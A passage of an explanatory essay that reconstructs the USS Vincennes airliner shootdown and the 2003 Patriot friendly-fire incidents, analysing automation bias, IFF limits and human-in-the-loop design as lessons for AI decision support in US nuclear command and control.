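# Lessons from automated air defense failures for AI advice in nuclear command

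## How do people and machines share decisions in air defense and nuclear warning?

Air defense means finding aircraft and missiles, identifying whose they are, and shooting down the hostile ones. Since the 1980s, computers have done much of this work in two American systems, Aegis on US Navy ships and Patriot, which the US Army fires from mobile launchers on land. In 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews mistakenly shot down a British jet and an American jet, killing everyone aboard.

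These accidents matter to nuclear policy because the people who run nuclear forces also want help from machines. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), General Anthony Cotton, as head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for American nuclear operations, said that the command would use artificial intelligence "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and keep a human in charge. That describes a decision-support system, which is software that gives a person an assessment or recommendation but leaves the decision to them. Air defense crews have used roughly this arrangement for forty years.

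### One engagement, step by step

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, a truck-mounted shelter where the crew sit at computer consoles. A battalion headquarters supervises several batteries from a similar shelter. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a field manual chapter, describes the official sequence from search to intercept. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist with some 35 years' experience of the system, goes through the same steps and distinguishes what the machine does from what the crew does.

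Machines do almost all of the detection. When the radar picks up an object, the computer opens a track, which is a running record of the object's position, speed, height and assigned identity. The crew works from these tracks, so it matters which ones reach the screen. Aegis crews can switch on a rule that automatically removes tracks that meet preset criteria for false ones, such as echoes from bad weather (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, 2024).

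Next the computer classifies the object, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile, or a missile that homes in on radars. The crew adds information the radar cannot supply, such as that a friendly flight is due back along that route. Hawley calls Patriot's automated engagement logic brittle, meaning that it fails in unusual or ambiguous situations that its designers did not foresee. Such situations are common in the crowded lower airspace over a battlefield. The type of object also affects how much time the crew has to respond. A ballistic missile arrives so fast that, in Hawley's judgment, people cannot take a direct part in every step of the engagement.

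Identification classifies an object as unknown, friendly or hostile, according to the Army's manual. On both Patriot and Aegis, a crew member can assign the identity by hand or let the computer do it. Both methods use much the same evidence, according to Kahn and colleagues: the object's position, speed, electronic signals and response to a radio query. A Patriot battalion normally discusses identification with its brigade on one voice line and engagement on another, with a different person on each.

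To decide whether to shoot at a target labeled hostile, the crew must also apply the rules of engagement, the orders that specify when it may fire. The computer ranks the threats and sends the launch command to a launcher. The operating mode determines whether the system needs a person's approval to fire or fires unless a person stops it.

After launch, the radar tracks both the missile and the target and exchanges data with the missile, and an operator can still abort the missile in flight. The operator has only the flight time to do this, and needs some reason to doubt the target's label, which everyone accepted moments earlier.

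The order of these steps strongly influences the operator's role. At the firing stage, the console already shows a hostile object at the top of a ranked list, so the operator is deciding whether to shoot it rather than trying to identify a bare radar echo.

### Identification friend or foe

The radio query in that sequence is called identification friend or foe, or IFF. A transmitter working with the radar sends coded pulses toward the aircraft. An automatic radio on board, called a transponder, sends a code back, and the computer attaches the reply to the matching track. Civil airliners answer in unencrypted modes, with a number assigned by air traffic control. Military aircraft can also answer in an encrypted mode (Mode 4, for American forces in 2003), which works only if the aircraft carries the current key.

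A correct encrypted reply is therefore strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but IFF cannot identify enemies. A missing reply is weak evidence of anything, because the transponder may be broken or switched off, someone may have loaded an expired key, the aircraft's own body may block the antenna, or the equipment that sent the query may be faulty. An airliner holds no key, so it always fails the encrypted test. Its unencrypted reply does not prove it is civilian, because a military aircraft can send the same kind. When two aircraft are close together on the screen, one aircraft's reply can also be assigned to the other's track.

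The American services knew about some of this before the Iraq war. In November 2001 a senior Pentagon council told them to strengthen their Mode 4 procedures, and the resulting handbook, the Air, Land, Sea Application Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002), covers situations that could hinder the system's use. In a 1991 training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues, the Navy had warned its Aegis crews that IFF equipment may well malfunction, and told them to get as many friendly aircraft as possible to look at a contact that did not answer. If time was short, however, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". This rule is defensible for a ship that may have only moments to defend itself, but it means that crews treat a contact as hostile because information is missing, when they have no time to check.

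### Loops, and misplaced trust

A person is in the loop when the system acts only if that person approves, and on the loop when it acts unless that person stops it. A Patriot operator who must authorize each launch is in the loop, while one who supervises automatic fire and can halt it is on the loop. Hawley thinks people are very bad at supervising, because it demands long stretches of unbroken attention and then enough understanding of the whole situation to overrule the machine at short notice. Being in the loop also guarantees less control than it seems to, because approval can become a reflex. American policy has long required "positive human control" over such weapons, but in Hawley's experience officials have accepted little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" as meeting that requirement.

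One possible reason that someone who has to approve each shot would approve a wrong one is automation bias, which means relying on an automated aid more than its accuracy warrants instead of checking for oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on the aid's wrong advice, as when a crew fires at a friendly jet because the console shows an incoming missile. An error of omission is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a crew lets an attacker through because the software has removed its track as clutter.

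People can also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, by rejecting automated advice that is correct or more reliable than their own judgment. An example would be a crew that keeps believing an aircraft is diving to attack when their display correctly shows it climbing. The goal is calibrated trust, which matches how accurate the aid is in the situation at hand. A crew with calibrated trust might accept the radar's speed reading but look for a second source when a hostile label is based only on a missing IFF reply.

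The words "in the situation at hand" matter, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a system correctly labels every enemy aircraft hostile, but also labels 1 percent of friendly aircraft hostile. In a sky with 1,000 friendly aircraft and one enemy, it will produce about eleven hostile labels, ten of them wrong. In a sky with 100 of each, it will produce about 101, only one of them wrong. A crew should therefore trust the same machine's hostile labels much less in the first sky than in the second.

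A terrible outcome therefore does not by itself prove automation bias. A crew in the second sky that fires on the one mislabelled friendly aircraft has made an error of commission, but it may have trusted the system about as much as its reliability warranted. Judging whether the crew was biased requires knowing how reliable the aid was under those conditions, what else the crew could have checked, and how long it had.

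### From a missile launch to the president

Nuclear warning follows similar steps, but it involves more people and there is no option to abort. Suppose Russia launches missiles at the United States from its territory. Infrared satellites detect the rockets' heat almost immediately. Ground stations send the data to STRATCOM, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks. Software combines the sensor feeds and generates an alert when the data cross preset thresholds, according to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*. Duty teams must then say how confident they are that the attack is real.

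Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, a timeline by a former American missile launch officer, estimates what happens minute by minute.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the missile and transmit the data |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in an attack |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call advisers into a conference |
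| 9 to 10 | The STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat and the response options, and recommends one |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; the teams confirm the attack |
| 10 to 17 | The president hears updates and deliberates |
| 17 to 20 | The president gives an order; the Pentagon checks the president's identity and transmits it |
| 20 to 27 | Crews authenticate the order and fire land-based missiles |
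| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

On this estimate, the president has about seven minutes to think. In a brief on launch authority, the Congressional Research Service reports a similar figure from outside analysts of less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Missiles from a submarine closer to the coast might arrive in half the time.

In Blair's sequence, the president hears the options before the ground radars have contributed much, if anything. Yet American practice is to confirm an attack with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, and the radars are supposed to be the second. Saltini and colleagues describe that confirmation as a condition for any alert at all, which is hard to reconcile with Blair's timing. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, is closer to Blair and warns that a president might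 order a launch before the ground systems can add anything. Much of the procedure is secret, and the public accounts do not settle when confirmation happens.

The conference is a limited check on the president. Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, told Knight-Boyle that increasingly senior people join the call until, if necessary, someone brings in the president. In a massive surprise attack, officers would probably skip most of these steps and call the president immediately. Blair writes that advisers sometimes fail to join in time and that those who do only listen unless the president asks for their views. Only the president has authority to order a launch, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

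The deadline is partly a choice, because it comes from wanting the option to fire land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them or cut the president off from the forces. A president could instead wait and rely on the submarines, which may well survive. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study for the Pentagon, point out that a president can always decline to fire and that some nuclear decisions would allow hours or days. They also argue that holding back could sometimes leave the country worse off, so a president who knew all this might still feel bound by the seven minutes.

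### Where advice fits

Specialists often don't clearly distinguish between the abbreviations NC2 and NC3. NC2, nuclear command and control, is the exercise of authority over nuclear forces. NC3 adds the communications and systems that make this possible, such as satellites, radars, command aircraft and secure links. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate of 250 systems. When the president orders a launch, that is an act of NC2, and it relies on the NC3 network to deliver the warning and transmit the order.

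In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, lists five functions within NC2: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces. A rule that only a human may decide on a launch applies to the last two. It still allows software in planning and monitoring, where some is already in use. Saltini and colleagues describe automated threat assessment in the warning system, and programs at STRATCOM and NORAD that present options and their consequences to leaders who have little time. Shanahan worries at least as much about AI outside NC3, in intelligence analysis or conventional sensors, because its output could reach nuclear decision-makers without their knowing that a machine helped produce it.

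An AI that only advises can still change what a person decides. Software might report a nonexistent attack with high confidence, and a president might believe it. Or it might correctly identify the signals as noise, and frightened officers might dismiss the finding. In both cases people keep full authority over the weapons but may use it disastrously. The question is how likely a machine's advice is to cause either mistake, and what makes the mistake less likely. No nuclear crisis has ended in a launch that investigators could study, but air defense crews with automated aids have fired on the wrong aircraft, and investigators have reconstructed what was on their screens.

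## Why did the USS Vincennes shoot down an airliner in 1988?

On July 3, 1988, the Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 that had just left the Iranian city of Bandar Abbas for Dubai. All 290 people on board died. The crew thought the plane was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving toward them, but the airliner was climbing along its normal route. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded radar data and many of the crew's console actions, so investigators could compare the recorded data with what the crew believed.

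Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the American inquiry, which produced the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report. It includes comments from two of his superiors, General George Crist of Central Command and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who disagree on some important points. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, also investigated, but much of its information came from the Americans. Iran objected to this in a pleading at the International Court of Justice, *Case Concerning the Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988* (1990). The recorded data deserve the most weight. The crew's memories are less reliable, and the finding that nobody aboard the Vincennes was negligent comes from the U.S.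 military itself.

### What the crew expected

In May 1987 an Iraqi jet mistakenly hit the American frigate USS Stark with two missiles in the Persian Gulf. The Stark never fired in its own defense, and 37 of its crew died. ICAO's investigators called that attack "of particular relevance in the chain of events" behind the loss of Flight 655, and the United States quoted that passage in its filing to the court.

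According to Crowe, the rules of engagement revised after the attack on the Stark made clear that captains did not have to wait until someone shot at them, and that they had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their ships. The United States also issued a notice asking pilots to monitor the distress frequencies and identify themselves when called, and warning that silence could put them at risk. The revised rules made a captain less likely to repeat the Stark's error but, unless his information also improved, more likely to fire on an innocent aircraft.

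The crew had particular reasons to worry about Bandar Abbas, where airliners shared the airfield with the Iranian air force. During a battle in the same waters in April 1988, Iran sent up F-4 fighters from there, and an American ship damaged one that ignored its warnings. Iran had since moved F-14s to the airfield. On July 2 another American ship warned an F-14 away, and intelligence reports predicted some kind of attack over the Fourth of July weekend.

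Crews could also reasonably have learned from radio challenges that an aircraft worth challenging was probably military. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges, 125 to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Airliners were common, with more than 1,700 flights passing through a single regional control center in one week that July, but most flew high and were easy to recognize, so crews rarely had to question them. The lesson was therefore a poor guide to an airliner that had just taken off and was still low, close to the coast and heading toward a warship.

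Commander David Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides, thought the Vincennes was also looking for action. In an article that Iran quoted, he described its conduct over the previous month as "consistently aggressive". This is one officer's impression, and the Fogarty report instead credits the Vincennes's captain, Will Rogers, with restraint for holding his fire longer than he had planned.

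### Seven minutes

The Vincennes was already fighting when the airliner took off. Iranian gunboats had been harassing merchant ships that morning, and the crew of the Vincennes's helicopter reported that one group had fired at them. The Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery approached the boats and opened fire at 10:13 local time. Iran says the American ships were in its territorial waters, while the United States says they acted in self-defense.

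At 10:20 one of the Vincennes's two guns jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other. Books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information center, the room where Rogers and his operators worked. Rogers kept his display on the boats. He relied on an officer at his side for information about aircraft, and that officer relied on petty officers at other consoles.

The sequence below comes mainly from the Fogarty report. Some of the times for human actions are estimates, and distances are in nautical miles from the Vincennes.

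| Local time | What Aegis recorded | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | New track at 47 miles, sending civilian code 6760 | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:18 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | The identification supervisor checks the airline schedule |
| 10:19 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | Radio warnings begin |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor sees a military code and reports a possible F-14 |
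| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The air warfare officer tells headquarters the ship will fire at 20 miles; another officer suggests it is an airliner |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Rogers decides not to fire yet |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Reports of a descent reach Rogers |
| 10:24 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet at launch; 8 miles, 13,500 feet at impact | Rogers turns the firing key |

Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard that the aircraft might be a threat. Crist thought Rogers really had less than a minute to make the decision.

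The airline schedule might have helped the crew identify the plane. It listed Flight 655 for 9:50, but the plane left 27 minutes late, which Crowe counts among the reasons for suspicion. Iran replied that no other airliner was due out of Bandar Abbas across the Gulf early that morning, and that the crew should have known this one had not yet passed. That is a good argument, but the identification supervisor did not have a calm minute to work it out.

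### A reply from the wrong aircraft

Throughout the flight, the airliner answered Aegis's automatic IFF queries only with code 6760 in Mode III, the civilian mode. The military code came from a separate device that the identification supervisor used at his console to query aircraft by hand.

This device displayed replies only from a limited area, called the range gate. When the supervisor selected the airliner just after takeoff, he set the gate over Bandar Abbas. The gate did not follow the aircraft automatically, and he left it in place for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew toward the ship. A reply then appeared in Mode II, which only military aircraft use, with the code 1100. The ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used that code, so he announced a possible F-14.

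The Fogarty report concludes that the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Atmospheric conditions that day formed a duct, a layer of air that carries radio signals much farther than usual. Nobody identified the aircraft, which might have been an F-14, an F-4 or a transport plane. A Pentagon spokesman had earlier ruled out this explanation. Although he had more time to think than the supervisor, he made the same mistake and insisted that the signal must have come from the patch of sky the ship was watching.

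The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who helped maintain the air picture, checked the report by querying the aircraft again. He received only the civilian mode but remained convinced it was an F-14. Another operator typed "F-14" beside the track on one of the large shared screens, where the crew's guess then appeared as part of the Aegis picture.

The mistake may have started before the code was read. Several people remembered hearing about an F-14 or an F-4 in the first minute, before the supervisor's report. If they remembered correctly, the reading reinforced a suspicion that people in the room had already voiced.

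### The reported dive

According to the Aegis data, the airliner climbed continuously until the missiles hit it. But when it was between 15 and 12 miles away, the tactical information coordinator began reporting over an internal voice circuit that it was descending. Crowe estimates that Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports.

The correct altitude was on a small text display at the coordinator's console. The air warfare officer had the same kind of display in front of him, but he passed the report to Rogers without checking it. The large screens showed each aircraft's position, course and label but could not show its current altitude. To see whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to compare successive numbers on the text display. Fogarty recommended adding altitude to the large screens, one of several changes to Navy displays and training that followed.

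A recent reorganization of the crew also removed a check. Rogers had moved his best air warfare officer to the seat beside him and given that officer's former post to someone less experienced. The tactical information coordinator thought the new officer was weak and began to take the lead himself. He testified that he repeated his warnings in every gap on the voice circuit because he feared that people busy with the gunboats would forget the aircraft, and by the end he was reportedly shouting.

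It is unclear why he reported a dive. The Fogarty report raises the possibility that he called out only the range, which was falling, and that others mistook it for the altitude. Or he may have confused the two numbers himself.

The other explanation is scenario fulfillment, unconsciously reading new data to fit an event one already expects. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested it to the investigators. On their account, the coordinator was tired, under stress and certain he was watching an F-14 that was ignoring warnings. He expected an attacking fighter to dive and speed up, so he perceived the aircraft doing both. In their words, "the mind may reject incongruent data" to keep its picture consistent.

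This diagnosis fits the coordinator's failure to change his mind after his own IFF query, but it was made after the fact. The two specialists reached Bahrain after the hearings had ended, and Fogarty says only that stress and unconscious distortion "may have played a major role".

The Islamic Republic of Iran dismissed the theory as not credible, arguing that the numbers were simple and many people could see them. The ship's own radio warnings gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet, which proves that some of the crew were reading Aegis correctly. However, the last warning to mention altitude went out when the aircraft was about 20 miles away, before the coordinator first reported a dive, so the warnings cannot show what he perceived in the final minute.

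A change in the airliner's track number may also have caused confusion. The Vincennes first reported the airliner as track 4474, but the number changed to 4131 while the aircraft was still more than 30 miles away. At 10:22 an operator called up 4474 for five seconds and got a different aircraft, 110 miles from the ship and flying at 448 knots. Anyone who used the old number could therefore have read out the wrong aircraft's speed and altitude.

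Fogarty rejects one version of this idea, because no second aircraft shared the number 4131 on the data link between ships. But an operator could still have used the old number by mistake. The other aircraft was flying at close to the 445 knots that the Vincennes later reported for its target, but at 11,900 feet, well above the 7,800 feet in the same report. This is too little evidence to conclude that such a mistake explains the reports of a dive.

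Several operators remembered seeing an altitude of 7,800 feet around the time of the launch, and one said, "That, I haven't been able to get out of my mind." Aegis recorded that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as the wreck fell toward the sea. At least some of the testimony about a dive therefore describes an aircraft that the Vincennes had already destroyed. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Fogarty's findings with Crowe's first public statements, in which he wrongly said the plane was diving and between 7,000 and 9,000 feet.

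The senior officers disagreed about whether the false reports changed the outcome. Crist thought the last one "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack, and Rogers would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft like an F-14. Rogers's earlier hesitation supports Crist's view. He had declined to fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no fighter radar, so he still wanted confirmation, and the reported dive seemed to provide it.

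### Unanswered warnings and nearby ships

American ships repeatedly called the airliner by radio and got no answer. Aviation Safety Network's *Unlawful Interference Airbus A300B2-203 EP-IBU, Sunday 3 July 1988*, a summary of the ICAO inquiry, counts seven warnings on a military distress frequency that the airliner's radios could not receive. ICAO found that four more went out on the civilian distress frequency, three from the Vincennes and one from the Sides, according to UPI (1988). Iran denied that these four had reached the pilots in any usable form, but a British warship heard and recorded the Vincennes's calls.

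Iran Air told its pilots to monitor the civilian frequency at all times in the Gulf, and Crowe called their failure to respond negligent. The Fogarty report is less critical, saying the pilots were probably not listening, because they were busy with the climb and air traffic control.

The pilots might not have recognized the calls as meant for them anyway. One began "Unidentified aircraft on course 207, speed 350, altitude 7000". A pilot would have had to match this description to his own plane, but the speed given was ground speed, which could differ from the airspeed on his instruments. Only the final civilian warning, from the Sides, included the airliner's transponder code. Iran calculated that this warning came 39 seconds before impact and that the pilots spent 11 of those seconds talking to Bandar Abbas. The Vincennes had no equipment to hear that conversation, according to the Los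 Angeles Times article *Iran Assails World Body’s Ruling on Airbus Downing*.

The aircraft's silence was weak evidence that it was hostile, because an airliner that had not heard or recognized the warnings would also have been silent. The crew may have given the silence more weight because an Iranian military patrol plane had answered the Vincennes a few minutes earlier and promised to stay away.

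Much of the other evidence also did little to distinguish a fighter from an airliner, although a long list of such evidence can feel convincing. Fogarty lists sixteen grounds for the decision to fire, one of which is simply the Stark incident. The reported military code and loss of altitude contradicted the Aegis data. Several other grounds were true but could equally describe an airliner. For example, the aircraft took off from the shared airfield, flew toward the ship, and gave off no detectable radar signals.

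At 10:21 an officer on the Vincennes saw the aircraft slowly climbing, jumped up, and correctly told Rogers and the air warfare officer that it was a "possible COMAIR", meaning commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The published timeline, which has many deletions, records no further discussion.

On the Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, operators saw the civilian code and the climb and decided that the flight was taking pilgrims to Mecca. Two of them remembered telling the ship's tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. Carlson concluded that the aircraft was no threat because its course would take it clear of his ship, it was emitting no radar signals, and he thought an F-14 had little ability to attack ships. He had not established that it was an airliner, but his conclusion would have been sound even if it had been an F-14. The timeline shows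 no message from the Sides telling the Vincennes that the aircraft might be civilian.

Iran adds that the Elmer Montgomery did not treat the aircraft as hostile either. But that ship's radar never detected the aircraft, so this is not independent support.

### Did the crew trust Aegis too much or too little?

Some writers present the Vincennes as a case of people trusting a machine too much. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a paper mainly about an experiment with military cadets, presents it as a case of people trusting a machine too little, or algorithm aversion. The paper says that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output.

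The Vincennes's operators, not its Aegis system, assigned the aircraft's radar track its only two identities, "unknown, assumed enemy" and "F-14". Crowe notes that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to recognize types of aircraft, and that this still depended on human judgment. Operators could not even tell a large aircraft from a small one by radar. The system held a civilian code, a position, a speed and a rising altitude that all fitted an airliner, but these did not prove it was one, because Iranian military aircraft had used civilian codes and followed airline routes before.

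The aversion reading is right that the computer's data were better than the crew's beliefs. Fogarty thought Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the computer's information. The air warfare officer also came close to describing a preference for people over machines when he testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable.

Still, his account was that he didn't look at the altitude, not that he saw it and disbelieved it. Rogers, too, routinely relied on operators instead of reading the text display himself, because they had more training with it. Both men trusted colleagues whose job was to read the machine for them. The case for aversion is stronger for the tactical information coordinator, but only if he saw the correct altitude and overrode it. If he confused range with altitude, he was trying to follow Aegis and misread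 it.

Excessive trust in a machine fits the IFF error better. The identification supervisor accepted a reading from his hand-operated device without checking the position of its range gate, and the device did not warn him that the gate had not moved with the aircraft. The reading was genuine, but he attributed it to the wrong aircraft. This resembles automation bias, although the device gave him a raw signal and made no recommendation.

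So the crew gave too much weight to a doubtful IFF reading and too little to a reliable altitude reading, both from the same ship's equipment. With calibrated trust, they would have relied more on the altitude. It is misleading to ask whether they trusted "Aegis" too much or too little, because they made both mistakes.

Trust in Aegis's reputation was another factor. At 10:21 the air warfare officer asked the regional commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, to agree to the plan to shoot down an F-14. Less agreed, on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. The Fogarty report says that his confidence in Rogers and in the capability of Aegis contributed to that decision. Less had no usable live data link to the Vincennes, so he could not see the Aegis data himself and relied on the crew, who were misreporting it.

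## Why did Patriot batteries shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

In two shootdowns during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's computer misidentified a friendly aircraft and soldiers accepted the identification, whereas the crew of the Vincennes had identified their target themselves. At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado over Kuwait, killing its pilot and navigator. On April 2, a Patriot battery near Karbala shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot radar that had locked on to his jet.

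There is less public evidence about these shootdowns than about the Vincennes. The main source on the Tornado is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a six-page summary of the British board of inquiry. US Central Command, which ran the war, released only brief findings. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that gives the Pentagon independent advice, published a short summary of a classified report. Some of the most important details about the F/A-18 come from Hawley, who led the Army's later efforts to keep Patriot operators vigilant.

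### An automatic mode from a nuclear-war system

Patriot has two operating modes: semi-automatic, with the operator in the loop, and automatic, with the operator on the loop. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes switching to automatic as trading control, because the person hands the task to the computer instead of sharing it. The two modes correspond to neighboring steps on a ten-step scale of automation reproduced in the paper, but the practical difference is larger than that suggests, because if an operator is confused and does nothing, Patriot holds fire in semi-automatic mode and launches in automatic mode.

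An engineer working for Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the automatic mode's engagement logic came from Safeguard, the first operational American defense against ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once someone authorized Safeguard to engage, its computer ran the battle mostly by itself. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for a system meant to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space, because few friendly aircraft would be there and hesitation could lead to the loss of a city.

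Patriot fires at altitudes where friendly jets fly, so a wrong shot can kill people on its own side. Yet its automatic mode was close to all-or-nothing. Hawley complains that it offered few "decision leverage points", places where an operator could influence an engagement without taking over the whole task.

When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it saw the danger of automatic mode, and its guidance told crews not to use it. Designers had included the mode because it was available and might help in some Cold War emergencies. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for semi-automatic operation, so crews switched to automatic. Hawley declines to judge how many Scuds the crews stopped, but says the Army came home "very full of itself" and began to trust automatic mode too much.

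There had been warning signs in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Patriots also fired at targets that did not exist, because their radars picked up electronic noise from other American equipment. An Army official admitted this in September 1992, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*.

In 2003, Patriot's assigned job was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board notes that Patriot had no role against aircraft, though crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. These orders did little to protect friendly aircraft, because both shootdowns began when Patriot classified something as a missile.

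### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried the track by IFF and got no answer. According to the Ministry of Defence, they had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

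Patriot's computer identified missiles by their flight path and other features, including the lack of a reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. A reply in the encrypted Mode 4 would have prevented the computer from labeling the aircraft a missile. When the crew sent their own query and got no reply, this may have felt like confirmation, but it added very little because the computer had already taken the lack of a reply into account.

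The British board concluded that the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had a fault. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 before engine start and found it working, but there is no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any IFF query during the mission. The most likely cause was a type of power failure that might not trigger a cockpit warning. There were procedures for flying home without IFF, but the crew could follow them only if they knew theirs had failed.

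Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1. The battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, possibly because it had no direct link to its battalion headquarters. The board thought the missing codes made the accident more likely. But if the power failure disabled the whole transponder, loading them would have made no difference.

The crew also could not see the wider air picture, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they reached headquarters through a radio relay at a neighboring battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was isolated, not that it was in automatic mode. The published findings do not specify the mode. According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile, which suggests that a soldier acted on the computer's wrong label, an error of commission.

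More information about the airspace might have given the crew reason to doubt the computer's "anti-radiation missile" label. Such a missile normally comes from an aircraft, so the label implied that an Iraqi jet had come within range. Iraqi jets never counterattacked in this war, according to *Fact*, a National Interest article on the friction between American pilots and Patriot crews. Nobody could be sure of that in the first days, but a headquarters that could see the whole airspace could have checked for hostile aircraft nearby. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the board thought they should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have.

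The Americans and the British drew different conclusions from largely the same evidence. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed the rules themselves among eight contributory factors.

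The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, which defends the Patriot crew, argues that the Tornado was descending much more steeply than in a normal landing and seemed to be seconds from impact. The board, which had the aircraft's data recorder, found that the airmen had followed the published speeds and heights for returning to base. Both accounts could be true if the published wartime approach was steep. In that case, the planners were partly at fault, because they had not taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account.

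### The F-16

On March 24, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, as Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported from a Central Command briefing.

The soldiers had put their battery on automatic and taken cover, and the system mistook the jet for an enemy, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Automatic mode relies on a person to stop a wrong engagement, but the crew had left the system to run without them. The pilot prevented a possible shootdown by attacking the battery first. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the pilot may have taken the battery for an Iraqi one and "did the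 right thing".

Other allied pilots had similar scares. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the analyst Benjamin Lambeth, who wrote that when Patriot radars locked onto them, pilots had to maneuver violently and radio the airborne control planes to get the battery to break its lock. In his last email home, White named avoiding Patriots as one of his top concerns, according to UPI (2003).

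### A second look that became an order to fire

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted someone to take a "second look" before Patriot fired. Hawley describes the arrangement they chose, which worked as follows:

1. Batteries stayed in automatic mode, so the computer continued to classify tracks and select targets.
2. Crews put their launchers on standby, so that no missile could leave.
3. When a threatening track appeared, people had a chance to examine it.
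4. If they wanted to engage, they returned a launcher to ready status, and the computer fired from the first one available.

No one gave a separate order to fire. "Ready" sounds like a preparation, and in semi-automatic mode it would have been one, because an operator would still have had to authorize the shot. In automatic mode, the order released a shot that the computer had already chosen. Its effect therefore depended on the battery's mode, which the person giving the order might not have in mind.

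On April 2, a ballistic missile track appeared. The tactical director, who supervised engagements from the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know the batteries were in that mode or forgot under pressure.

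Under the new rule, nothing could launch without a human order, which appeared to put a person back in the loop. But the person giving that order was not necessarily deciding whether to shoot at a particular object. Switching the batteries to semi-automatic mode would have kept that decision separate, but crews would have lost the speed they needed against ballistic missiles.

### Was there anything on the track?

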